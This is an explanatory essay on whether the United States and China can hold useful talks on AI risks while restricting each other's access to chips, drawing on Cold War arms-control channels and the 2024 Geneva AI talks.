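# Dialogue on advanced AI between major powers in a divided technological order

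## Blocs, channels and the powers involved

The United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose AI models. They are building separate supply chains, groups of partner countries and governance bodies for AI, but they also talk to each other about its dangers. These talks range from summits and standing groups of officials to private meetings of scientists. They usually cover accidents, misuse by criminals or terrorists, military uses and the loss of human control over AI systems.

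The United States tightened its controls on AI chips in the same week of November 2026 that its president met China's. On 15 November the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, announced a new rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's word for AI). The rule is meant to stop customers in restricted countries, above all China, from using foreign data centres to rent American chips that they may not buy. It took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). On the same day, President Xi Jinping told President Donald Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should coordinate more closely against the safety risks of AI and keep it under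 human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

Can governments that deny each other a technology still talk usefully about its risks? And how does their division affect the spread of AI, and the rules for it, in the rest of the world?

### Kinds of talks, kinds of technology

A channel is a recurring or standing means of communication between rival powers, official or not. Diplomats sort channels by who takes part. Track one means talks between officials who can commit their governments. One example is the US–China Board of Trade, which grew out of the presidents' May 2026 summit in Beijing. Its officials first met on 13 November, by video, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Track two brings together private experts, scientists or former officials,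 who cannot commit a government. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, the American non-profit that published *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026), runs a programme of track-two dialogues. In track 1.5, serving officials, often in a private capacity, meet with outside experts. A well-known example is the Shangri-La Dialogue, a yearly security conference in Singapore attended by defence ministers, military officers and scholars. Participants with more authority tend to speak less candidly, because an official who speaks for a government keeps to instructions, while a retired general can try out an idea that the government may later adopt or disown.

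Talks can produce confidence-building measures, which are limited steps meant to lower the risk of misreading a rival without restricting its forces. One example is the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026 to alert each other to serious AI incidents. Neither side has to give up chips or models to use it.

An export control is a legal rule that forbids or licenses the sale or transfer of listed goods, software or services abroad. The November rule is one because it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. This computing power, or compute, is the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models, and it depends on physical hardware. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), Colossus, a data centre of the American company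 xAI, held 200,000 specialised Nvidia chips in March 2025, drew an estimated 300 megawatts, about as much as 250,000 American households, and contained about $7 billion worth of hardware. Governments can count, license and sometimes trace machines of that size, which is largely why export controls concentrate on chips.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Claude Mythos Preview, from the American company Anthropic, was a frontier model when it appeared. Mozilla used it to harden its Firefox browser in the spring of 2026. Most frontier models are proprietary, meaning the developer keeps the trained parameters, or weights, and lets customers use the model only through its own service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this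 with its R1 model in January 2025. The difference matters in a divided order because customs officers can stop a shipment of chips but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### Which powers, and why

In talks on advanced AI, a major power is a state whose decisions can change what the most capable models do or how fast they arrive. The United States and China clearly qualify. The evidence comes from a panel of 40 scientists that the UN General Assembly established in 2025. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, July 2026) found that about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers was in the United States, 15% in China and 10% in all other countries together. It also found that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the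 rest of the world 13.

The compute shares are rough estimates. The panel took them from the dataset of Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, which ends in March 2025 and covers, by their own estimate, only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. Pilz and colleagues caution that one additional system could noticeably shift the distribution, but they checked the country shares against other data and consider them broadly sound. China's share in the dataset rose to about 40% at the start of 2022 and then fell, and they are unsure whether this reflects a real change or the small sample. The shares also count machines by location. A company from another country may own them, and a customer on another continent may rent them through the cloud, which is the practice that the November rule concerns.

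Counting compute by owner points the same way, however. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The dataset's age is perhaps the more serious weakness. World capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and if that pace held, most of the compute in use in November 2026 did not yet exist when the dataset closed. The data are still good enough to show that the United States has several times as much compute as China, and that no third country comes near either. The five-point gap between China and the rest of the world is too small to be reliable.

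The United States has five times as much compute as China, but American developers' lead in number of notable models is much smaller. A notable model need not be a frontier model, so the count does not show that the two countries are level.

Russia belongs to the remaining 10%. Its economy is barely a tenth the size of China's, and sanctions bar most of its businesses from trading with the West, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Moscow has little to offer or withhold at the frontier of AI, but it matters because of its nuclear weapons. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) gives more than 5,000 warheads each for Russia and the United States, and more than 600 for China. An agreement to keep AI out of launch decisions would be incomplete without Russia, which has one of the two largest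 arsenals. Most of the old framework for nuclear agreements is gone. New START, the last nuclear arms pact between Washington and Moscow, expired in February 2026. When Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no negotiations on reducing arsenals.

China has consistently refused three-way talks on nuclear reductions with the United States and Russia, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. A cap on AI compute at present levels would hold China to a fraction of American capacity, so Chinese negotiators would probably object to it on similar grounds.

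The European Union's influence comes from its market and from one company, ASML of the Netherlands. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, American and Chinese developers alike will have to report serious incidents if they provide high-risk systems on the European market. Brussels can therefore set a common rule for two rivals who have not agreed on one. In 2026, however, the EU postponed the Act's high-risk obligations by 16 months, though its transparency rules took effect on 2 August (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). ASML has at least 80% of the world market for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on chips, so any American effort to keep advanced chipmaking out of China depends partly on a European government.

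### Two expectations

A technological bloc is a group of states that share suppliers, rules and restrictions for a technology and limit outsiders' access to it. Some expect that a world of such blocs would lack the trust, contacts and shared standards that dialogue depends on.

The argument about trust starts from how each side interprets the other's controls. *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says* (Tian, 2026) reports that in June 2026 commentators in *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, accused "some people" in the United States of a zero-sum mentality and pointed to limits on chips, cloud computing and investment. Officials who see the controls this way have reason to suspect that American proposals on AI safety are another way of holding China back. American officials may wonder whether a Chinese request for a technical exchange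 is really about safety. After the November rule, analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named the new chip curbs as one of the things that could test the détente. Contacts decline more slowly, as companies stop buying from each other, their engineers stop working together, and fewer people on either side know whom to call.

The United Nations panel found that jurisdictions lack comparable evaluation standards and coordinate little with each other. Two governments that test models differently may not agree that a given model is dangerous. But the finding is weaker evidence than it seems that division between blocs causes the problem. The panel was describing the whole world, including allies, and attributed part of the problem to developers largely designing the tests of their own models, which could also happen within a single bloc.

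The opposite expectation is that rivals need channels most, and can agree on narrow risks without trusting each other. Rivals, unlike allies, can clear up a misunderstanding only through channels they deliberately maintain, and their mistakes do more harm. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Liu (2026) argues that regular contact can reduce miscalculation and gives governments a place to complain before a dispute escalates. Some dangers also threaten both sides, and a government can want early warning of them even from a rival it dislikes. The UN panel warned that AI may let unskilled people carry out cyberattacks or misuse biotechnology, and that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. Even the *People's Daily* commentators who attacked the American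 controls called in the same piece for the two countries to work together on governing AI.

However, a channel may survive because it avoids the most important issues. Liu notes that the Board of Trade appears to cover only "non-sensitive goods", which would exclude chips, AI, export controls and Taiwan. Governments can also agree on a phrase but mean different things by it. Washington and Beijing both adopted "strategic stability" in May, but in Liu's reading Washington meant a rivalry calm enough for business, while Beijing meant respect for its core interests, above all Taiwan. The same could happen with "guardrails". Reuters reported that Trump said in Shenzhen that he and Xi agreed it was good to have them for AI. A Euronews article from the same day was titled *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

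Much of the disagreement is about whether governments would keep a given promise out of self-interest. A government that ignores a hotline for warnings mostly harms itself, so the hotline can work even between states that expect the worst of each other. But secretly breaking a limit on training large models might give a government a lead, so its rival will want either trust or a way to check compliance before it signs. Division may therefore ruin talks about limits while leaving talks about warnings mostly intact.

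If division deprives dialogue of its basis, channels should become fewer or go silent as controls tighten. If rivals can cooperate narrowly without trust, the modest channels should outlast the quarrels and produce something officials use. The events of November 2026 are not enough to tell which expectation is right. The presidents met despite new chip curbs, but governments plan such meetings long in advance, and the day-old curbs had had little time to do damage.

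### Five questions for every channel

Older channels have longer records, and five questions make those records comparable with the new ones.

1. Who speaks, and with what authority?
2. On what subject?
3. How closely does the channel depend on disputes over trade and security?
4. What did it produce?
5. What happened to it when relations worsened?

Participants' authority determines whether their statements are promises or only opinions. A channel's subject determines whether it covers the disputed technology or, like the Board of Trade, only easier goods. A channel may also depend on other disputes. Making progress or contact on one subject depend on another is called issue linkage, and there are many possible links between Washington and Beijing. Ng reports that the trade truce the presidents extended in 2026 runs only to 10 January 2027. At Shenzhen, Xi spoke about AI risks and Taiwan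 in the same conversation, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip.

The products of dialogue are easy to overrate. Joint declarations, lists of contact persons and working telephone lines all count as results, but only the contact lists and telephone lines change what an official can do in an emergency. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the Shenzhen declaration. The hardest evidence to get is how a channel performs when relations are bad, because it can only be gathered at such times. The Cold War and the US–China talks of 2024 are therefore useful for judging the arrangements of 2026.

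Export regimes and coalitions are not channels, so the five questions fit them poorly. Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on technology supply chains, and China's World AI Cooperation Organization exist mainly to organise each side's partners. They matter here because they can give the rivals something to bargain over or a reason to stop talking, and because they affect the spread of AI. For most countries, the spread is more pressing. The United Nations panel warned that a state that relies on foreign models and foreign cloud services may gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards and safeguards. The supplier can also threaten to withdraw the service. Open-weight models remove that threat, since nobody can revoke a copy that runs on local machines. But the developer cannot see or stop misuse of these models, so a country that uses them to avoid dependence must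 handle safety itself, often without the experts to do it.

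## Cold War arms talks alongside a Western embargo

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies jointly embargoed exports of advanced technology to communist countries. During those years, Washington and Moscow opened a hotline, limited their missile defences and agreed on rules for encounters between their warships at sea. The two blocs traded little with each other and built their own computers, aircraft and reactors. This period is the longest available test of whether governments can negotiate while one denies technology to the other.

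### CoCom and its leaks

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, managed the embargo from Paris. It rested on an informal understanding among governments, not a treaty. By the end it had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. They kept three lists, covering munitions, nuclear items, and industrial goods with both civilian and military uses. The industrial list caused most of the disputes because it covered the machine tools, computers and telephone equipment that European and Japanese companies wanted to sell.

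CoCom decided by unanimity, so when a government asked for an exception to let a company sell a listed item to a communist country, any other member could block the sale. Members granted many exceptions during the détente of the 1970s, but the United States refused them for the Soviet Union after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979. In the 1950s, China faced tighter controls than the Soviet Union. From 1985 it faced looser ones, because the United States wanted it as a counterweight to the Soviet Union.

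The embargo's weak point was enforcement, because each member policed its own companies under its own law. In October 1980 the KGB told an executive of Wako Koeki, a Japanese trading company, that it wanted a robot to make propellers for large vessels. Wako turned to Toshiba Machine, which agreed to sell milling machines that could shape a propeller blade along nine axes at once. CoCom's rules barred the export of such machines, so Toshiba Machine applied to the Japanese government for a licence to export a much simpler model. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the electronic controllers that steered the cutting heads. A Leningrad shipyard was soon using the machines to make submarine propellers. More precisely shaped propellers are quieter, which makes submarines harder to detect, since navies find them mainly by listening.

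Neither the Japanese nor the Norwegian government noticed the breach. A Wako employee, Kazuo Kumagai, reported the deal to CoCom in 1985, American officials pressed Japan to investigate, and in 1987 Japanese police arrested two Toshiba Machine executives. The harm is harder to establish than the breach, since Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived, partly because a ring of Americans spying for Moscow had revealed how easily the US Navy could hear them.

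Computers also got past the embargo, which delayed the Soviet Union more than it stopped it. Soviet engineers based their first IBM-like machine on an IBM 360/40 smuggled in through Poland, and spent years around 1970 working out how to copy it. By then IBM was already selling the next generation.

CoCom disbanded in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, dates from July 1996 and has 42 members, including Russia and many other former communist states but not China. Members agree on common control lists and tell each other about some of their sales and refusals, but each decides alone what to license. They have no agreed adversary and, unlike CoCom's members, cannot veto one another's exports. Changing the lists still requires consensus, so Russia can block an addition. Governments that want new controls on chipmaking equipment have had to arrange them in smaller groups.

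### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to limit nuclear technology came before the embargo and failed. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for international control to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would run or oversee all dangerous nuclear work, and no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would eventually give up its bombs.

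The problem was the order of the steps. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the Americans disclosed little and kept their weapons. Washington could have learned what it wanted and then walked away. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected that Moscow had only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium and thorium, and that the plan required it to show both at once. The Soviet counterproposal was just as lopsided. It called for all states to destroy their atomic weapons within three months, when only the United States had any. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union carried out its first atomic test in August 1949, the year CoCom began.

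Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better drafting would have saved the plan. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspectors, and many American officials valued their monopoly. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed secrets that Moscow considered vital. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

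The dispute over inspections returned in 1963. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the yearly quota of on-site inspections then summed up the two sides' disagreement over a comprehensive nuclear test ban. Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three, and the Americans wanted at least seven. That summer the two sides settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory, and left underground tests out of the ban.

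### Pugwash and missile defence

In 1957, 22 scientists from both blocs and from neutral countries met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. The Pugwash conferences that followed became the best-known track-two channel of the Cold War. Participants spoke for themselves, at least formally. Soviet delegates needed the Communist Party's approval to travel, so they were less independent than Western delegates, but they had better access to their government than most private citizens did.

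Their main claim to influence concerns missile defence. American scientists argued at a 1964 conference in Udaipur, India, that such defences would feed the arms race, because the other side would build more missiles to get through them. In a crisis, a country with good defences might also be tempted to strike first and rely on them to stop the weakened retaliation. Most Soviet participants and their government disagreed. When President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary raised the subject in June 1967, Premier Alexei Kosygin answered that defence was moral and attack was not. Yet in May 1972 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites.

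The political scientist Emanuel Adler argued in 1992 that experts caused much of this change. In his account, American scientists and strategists developed a theory of arms control, persuaded Washington of it, and spread it to Soviet colleagues through Pugwash and similar meetings. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) examines the influence of such experts inside the Soviet Union. Its evidence includes a July 1967 letter in which Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, urged the Party leadership to accept the American proposal to limit missile defences. Evangelista also explains why a few scientists could matter so much. In a centralised state, hardly anyone could reach the leaders, but those who did could change policy quickly.

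Alternatively, Moscow may have followed its interests. Its missile defence system around the capital was expensive and worked poorly. American radars and computers were better, and in August 1969 the US Senate approved an American system by one vote. If the Soviet government expected to lose a race in missile defence, it had good reason to call it off, regardless of what its scientists had heard in Udaipur.

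The timing favours this second view, since Soviet leaders rejected limits when only they were building defences and accepted them once the Americans were building too. But it does not fully explain why Soviet negotiators were proposing a treaty on missile defence alone by 1970, which would have been an odd request from a government that still considered defence harmless. The scientists probably supplied the reasoning, and the American programme made it urgent. Sakharov had not attended Pugwash, so the letter shows that the argument was circulating among Soviet weapons scientists but not that the conferences brought it there. Matthijs Maas, in *How Viable is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), concludes from the nuclear experience that organised communities of experts can "catalyze" arms control. That seems about right if it means that experts can speed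 up an agreement but do not create the conditions for it.

Pugwash meetings were also hard to interrupt. After Soviet tanks entered Czechoslovakia in August 1968, Washington postponed the official talks on strategic arms, which did not open until November 1969. The Pugwash scientists still met in France within weeks of the invasion.

### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, John F. Kennedy and Khrushchev negotiated mostly by letters that embassy staff had to encode, telegraph, decode and translate. Khrushchev's long offer of 26 October took about twelve hours to reach American officials in readable form. Before they answered it, a second, harsher message arrived with the demand that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey. The Soviet ambassador in Washington later recalled handing coded telegrams to a messenger on a bicycle. When Khrushchev agreed to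 withdraw the Soviet missiles, Radio Moscow broadcast his reply to save time.

The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and had it running by the end of August. It was a pair of teleprinter terminals, one in the Pentagon and one in Moscow, not the red telephone shown in films. Written messages gave each leader time to think, and each side wrote in its own language and left translation to the other. To encrypt the line without revealing either country's secret ciphers, the designers used commercial machines from a Norwegian company, with random key tapes that each side made for its own messages.

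During the Six-Day War in June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake. Johnson sent planes from an aircraft carrier to investigate and used the hotline to tell Kosygin why they were flying towards the fighting. Nobody can prove that the message prevented a clash, but a hotline can clear up this kind of misunderstanding. It cannot ensure that the messages sent over it are true. When Jimmy Carter used it to protest about the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops in, which Carter considered false.

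The hotline between Washington and Moscow stayed in use through every breakdown in arms talks. In November 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out of the Geneva talks on medium-range missiles because American missiles had begun to arrive in Western Europe. Eight months later, the Soviet and American governments agreed to add fax machines to the hotline.

### The Incidents at Sea agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet ships and aircraft shadowed each other constantly. Their crews often flew mock attacks on the other side's ships or steered across their paths to force them to turn. In May 1967 Soviet warships scraped an American destroyer, the *Walker*, on two successive days. The United States proposed talks the next year, and the delegations met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972.

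The US secretary of the navy, John Warner, and the commander-in-chief of the Soviet navy, Sergei Gorshkov, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, one day before the ABM Treaty. Under its rules, captains must avoid collisions, keep out of the other side's formations, and not manoeuvre through heavy traffic. Spying ships must keep a safe distance. Crews must not simulate attacks and must signal their intentions in an agreed code. Neither navy gave up ships or accepted inspectors. Complaints go through naval attachés, and officers from both navies meet every year to review the incidents.

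The agreement had an unpromising start. Earlier in May, President Richard Nixon had mined the ports of North Vietnam, where Soviet freighters unloaded, but Brezhnev held the summit anyway. In October 1973, another Middle East war brought both fleets into the eastern Mediterranean in strength, but they avoided a serious collision. The yearly reviews continued after the invasion of Afghanistan, while the United States was tightening CoCom's controls.

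The agreement had limits. In February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped the American cruiser *Yorktown* and the destroyer *Caron* in Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea. The Americans were asserting a right of passage that Moscow did not recognise there, and rules against accidents could not settle this legal dispute. The two governments later issued a joint statement on the right of passage. Even so, the naval agreement compares well with the grander agreement on the prevention of nuclear war that the same leaders signed in 1973, which contained general promises and had little effect. Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated the 1973 agreement, doubted whether it had been worth the effort.

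### How far the comparison with AI holds

Arms control includes both caps on weapons and measures such as hotlines, and many critics of the analogy with AI have only the caps in mind. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that what they call "count-and-cap" logic needs objects that inspectors can count. One AI model may write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email, and nothing in any inventory changes. (By the article's own note, the AI model Claude largely wrote the part that contains this argument.)

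In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) defend the analogy but concede much of this point. They recall that inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No comparable instrument can show in advance what an AI system will do.

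Dodge and Hochberg add that Moscow cheated on its treaties and that Beijing would too, while American courts would hold American companies to the rules. The Soviet Union did build a radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the ABM Treaty, but American satellites found it, and Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and took the radar down. For years it also ran a huge secret biological weapons programme in violation of the 1972 ban, which had no inspections. A cap on AI that nobody could check would probably be broken too. But Dodge and Hochberg also want strict export controls on AI hardware, and those depend on governments keeping at least rough track of chips. If governments can do that, the same information could help them check an agreement. The argument about counting also doesn't apply to the hotline or the naval rules, neither of which involved counting.

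Private ownership is a harder difference to deal with. Governments built the nuclear arsenals, and a captain in 1972 took orders from the officials who had signed the agreement. Companies build AI, and *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) says that the leading laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design rules. A company's engineers may well learn of a dangerous failure days before any official does, and a government cannot warn its rival of something it has not heard about. A warning line for AI therefore requires some duty on companies to report such failures to their own governments. CoCom is a useful precedent because it worked by licensing private exporters, though the Toshiba case shows that a government may believe false paperwork.

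Unlike a cap on missiles, a cap on AI would cost a country a great deal of civilian business. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects the nuclear analogy as a basis for policy partly because AI is a general-purpose technology. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) warns that an arms-control approach may not work for talks on testing and releasing frontier models because so much money is at stake.

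In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) suggest that the industrial technology of around 1900 is a closer comparison. No state would have given up using industrial technology in war, just as none will give up AI. But states did ban particular products of industry, including exploding bullets and poison gas, with mixed success. They argue that arms control has the best chance when a weapon looks more horrible than useful, the rule is simple, few states have to agree, and each can see whether the others comply. AI as a whole fails most of these conditions. A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons would meet more of them, because it is simple and concerns few states. However, Scharre and Lamberth note that a rival probably could not observe whether a government was complying.

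The state of the art in AI may also have moved on by the time negotiators finish, as Fujimoto and Benz point out. Earlier arms agreements had the same problem. The 1972 agreement on offensive missiles froze the number of launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both sides then added warheads. In 1899 governments at The Hague banned projectiles filled with poison gas, but Germany released the gas from canisters in the First World War. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that rules for a new technology last longer when they specify a weapon's purpose rather than technical details. A hotline is less affected because it can carry warnings about new dangers as well as old ones.

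The absence of an AI catastrophe counts against sweeping schemes for international control, but several minor accidents might be enough to produce a modest agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed everyone the danger of atomic weapons, while the accident risks of AI are subtler and depend more on theory. Asia Society expects no "Trinity Moment", a reference to the first atomic test, to focus minds in Washington and Beijing. But the Baruch Plan, proposed after Hiroshima, failed. The hotline followed a near miss, and the naval agreement followed years of minor collisions and angry protests.

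The comparison is weakest on supply chains. Soviet missiles did not depend on Western parts, and although Moscow resented CoCom, it did not demand an end to the embargo as a condition for arms talks. Chinese AI developers have relied heavily on chips that American companies design and Taiwanese factories make, and American manufacturers need rare-earth metals that China refines. Each government can hurt the other's industry at short notice, so trade restrictions are a subject of negotiation, as CoCom rarely was.

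Restrictions may even make a later agreement easier, according to Scharre and Lamberth, by keeping chip production in a few places where governments can control it. But they can also lead the excluded country to build its own industry. Zaidi and Dafoe note that today's great powers know much more about each other than Washington and Moscow did in 1946, which is one advantage for talks now.

### Lessons for AI talks

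The history supports modest measures much better than a cap on AI. Péczeli (2024) similarly argues that arms control can manage competition in new technologies but not limit their development. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control and point to confidence-building measures, such as the hotline and the naval rules. Both survived crises that stopped weapons negotiations, apparently because keeping them served each side's interests. The naval agreement also benefited from being run by the people who had the accidents. A similar arrangement for AI would need to include engineers as well as diplomats.

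The Baruch Plan is still useful as a warning. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, finds that scholars often use nuclear history to learn what will not work, and that the comparison need not be close for this purpose. One of the reviewed studies concludes that a proposal which locks in one country's lead will not look fair to its rival. A freeze on computing power would have this problem, and a Chinese plan that asked the Americans to share their models first would look just as unfair in Washington.

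Sharing safety techniques is likely to be harder than sharing warnings. Another study in Hatz's review, on nuclear safety cooperation, found that simple safeguards passed between rivals more easily than complex ones. The complex ones required close technical work and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. Methods for controlling advanced AI are probably closer to the complex kind. Pugwash offers some hope, because its scientists spent years explaining a difficult idea to each other before their governments were ready to act on it. But such expert contacts need participants who can reach their leaders, and they produce results slowly, if at all.

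Cold War channels for reducing risk survived quarrels, but that lesson may be the one that transfers least well to China. In July 2024 China broke off talks with the United States on reducing nuclear risks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*), and that dispute is certain to recur. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had treated similar channels, the hotline and the naval reviews, as too useful to give up over Afghanistan.

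## The first official US–China AI talks, 2024

China had closed several channels over Taiwan two years before it broke off the nuclear talks. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island in August 2022, Beijing cancelled talks between theatre commanders, talks on defence policy, and meetings on safety at sea under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (*The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022). It also suspended joint work on drugs, cross-border crime, legal assistance, the return of illegal migrants and climate change. The maritime meetings were the nearest equivalent to the Soviet–American naval reviews.

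### Woodside, November 2023

The official AI talks grew out of the effort to repair this damage. President Joe Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. They restored the three military channels after a 15-month gap and agreed to work together again against drug trafficking. AI was a new subject, and the two governments described it differently in their readouts, the summaries each side publishes after a meeting.

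The American account, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (American Presidency Project, 2023), says that government talks should "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety". The Chinese account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), lists "government talks on AI" among several kinds of cooperation and doesn't mention risk or safety. It also reports that Xi objected to American export controls, investment screening and sanctions as an attempt to stifle China's technological progress. Washington seems to have wanted to discuss the dangers of AI, while Beijing seems to have wanted a sign of better relations and a hearing for its complaints. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, called the agreement to talk "a modest deliverable" and noted that its form and substance were unclear.

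### Geneva, 14 May 2024

The delegations met in Geneva six months later. Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology and national security at the White House's National Security Council, led the American side with Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Commerce Department also sent officials. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. Yang's delegation came from six bodies:

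- the Ministry of Foreign Affairs
- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency
- the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- the Communist Party's Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission

The talks were track-one, meaning between government officials, but none of the officials taking part was senior enough to change national policy on chips. Neither government listed its defence ministry among the participants.

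Washington had limited the agenda in advance. An American official told reporters that the talks would focus on risk and safety, especially in advanced systems, and would not aim at "any particular deliverables", according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). In a Reuters report carried by CNBC Africa, *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, an official said that there would be no technical collaboration and that American technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation". Xi had raised those policies at Woodside.

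The two sides issued no joint statement. The table compares the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) with the English version of China's readout, the State Council's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
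| Risk | Both sides described their approaches to safety and risk management. AI has to be safe, secure and trustworthy if countries are to benefit from it. | Both sides discussed risks, governance and ways to promote AI's development. They recognised both opportunities and risks. |
| Misuse | Washington raised concerns about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (China). | No mention |
| United Nations | No mention. Washington wants to keep building a "global consensus" on safe AI. | The UN should be the "main channel" for governing AI, and countries should agree on a global framework and standards. |
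| US restrictions | No mention | Beijing made clear its "solemn position" on American "restrictions and repression". |
| Next steps | Both countries need open lines of communication on AI risk. | Both sides will carry out what the presidents agreed at Woodside. |

Each government omitted the other's complaint from its readout. The readouts overlap on risk, but neither names a specific danger, such as a cyberattack or the loss of control over a system. The United States also didn't explain what it meant by China's "misuse" of AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a newsletter article on the two rounds of diplomacy, suggests that the term referred to surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses.

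The two sides differ over the UN because they disagree about who should write the rules. According to Geopolitechs, Beijing does not want a small group of countries to set them, while Washington avoids words as firm as "rules" and "standards". China's protest about restrictions sounds harsher in the official English version, which uses "repression", than in the Geopolitechs translation, which uses "pressure". Either way, Beijing put on record that it had raised a subject Washington had declared closed.

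*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports a less polite account from four people who attended. By their account, the Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese officials dismissed their worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. This is probably the American view, since it describes American hopes and disappointment, but the protest in the Chinese readout supports the part about export controls.

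### Why no second round followed

Nine weeks after the Geneva meeting on AI, China suspended a separate channel on nuclear arms control, which had met only once, in November 2023. Neither government cancelled the AI talks. On 17 July 2024, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that American arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for another round of the nuclear talks. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) reports that in June alone, Washington had approved possible sales of $300 million in fighter aircraft parts and $360 million in drones and loitering munitions. The State Department replied that tying arms control to the arms sales made an arms race more likely.

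Taiwan may not have been the whole reason. The journalist who asked Lin the question said American officials had been complaining for weeks that China was declining a new round of talks and not answering their proposals. Beijing had long been reluctant to discuss its much smaller arsenal, so the arms sales may have given it a convenient reason to leave the talks.

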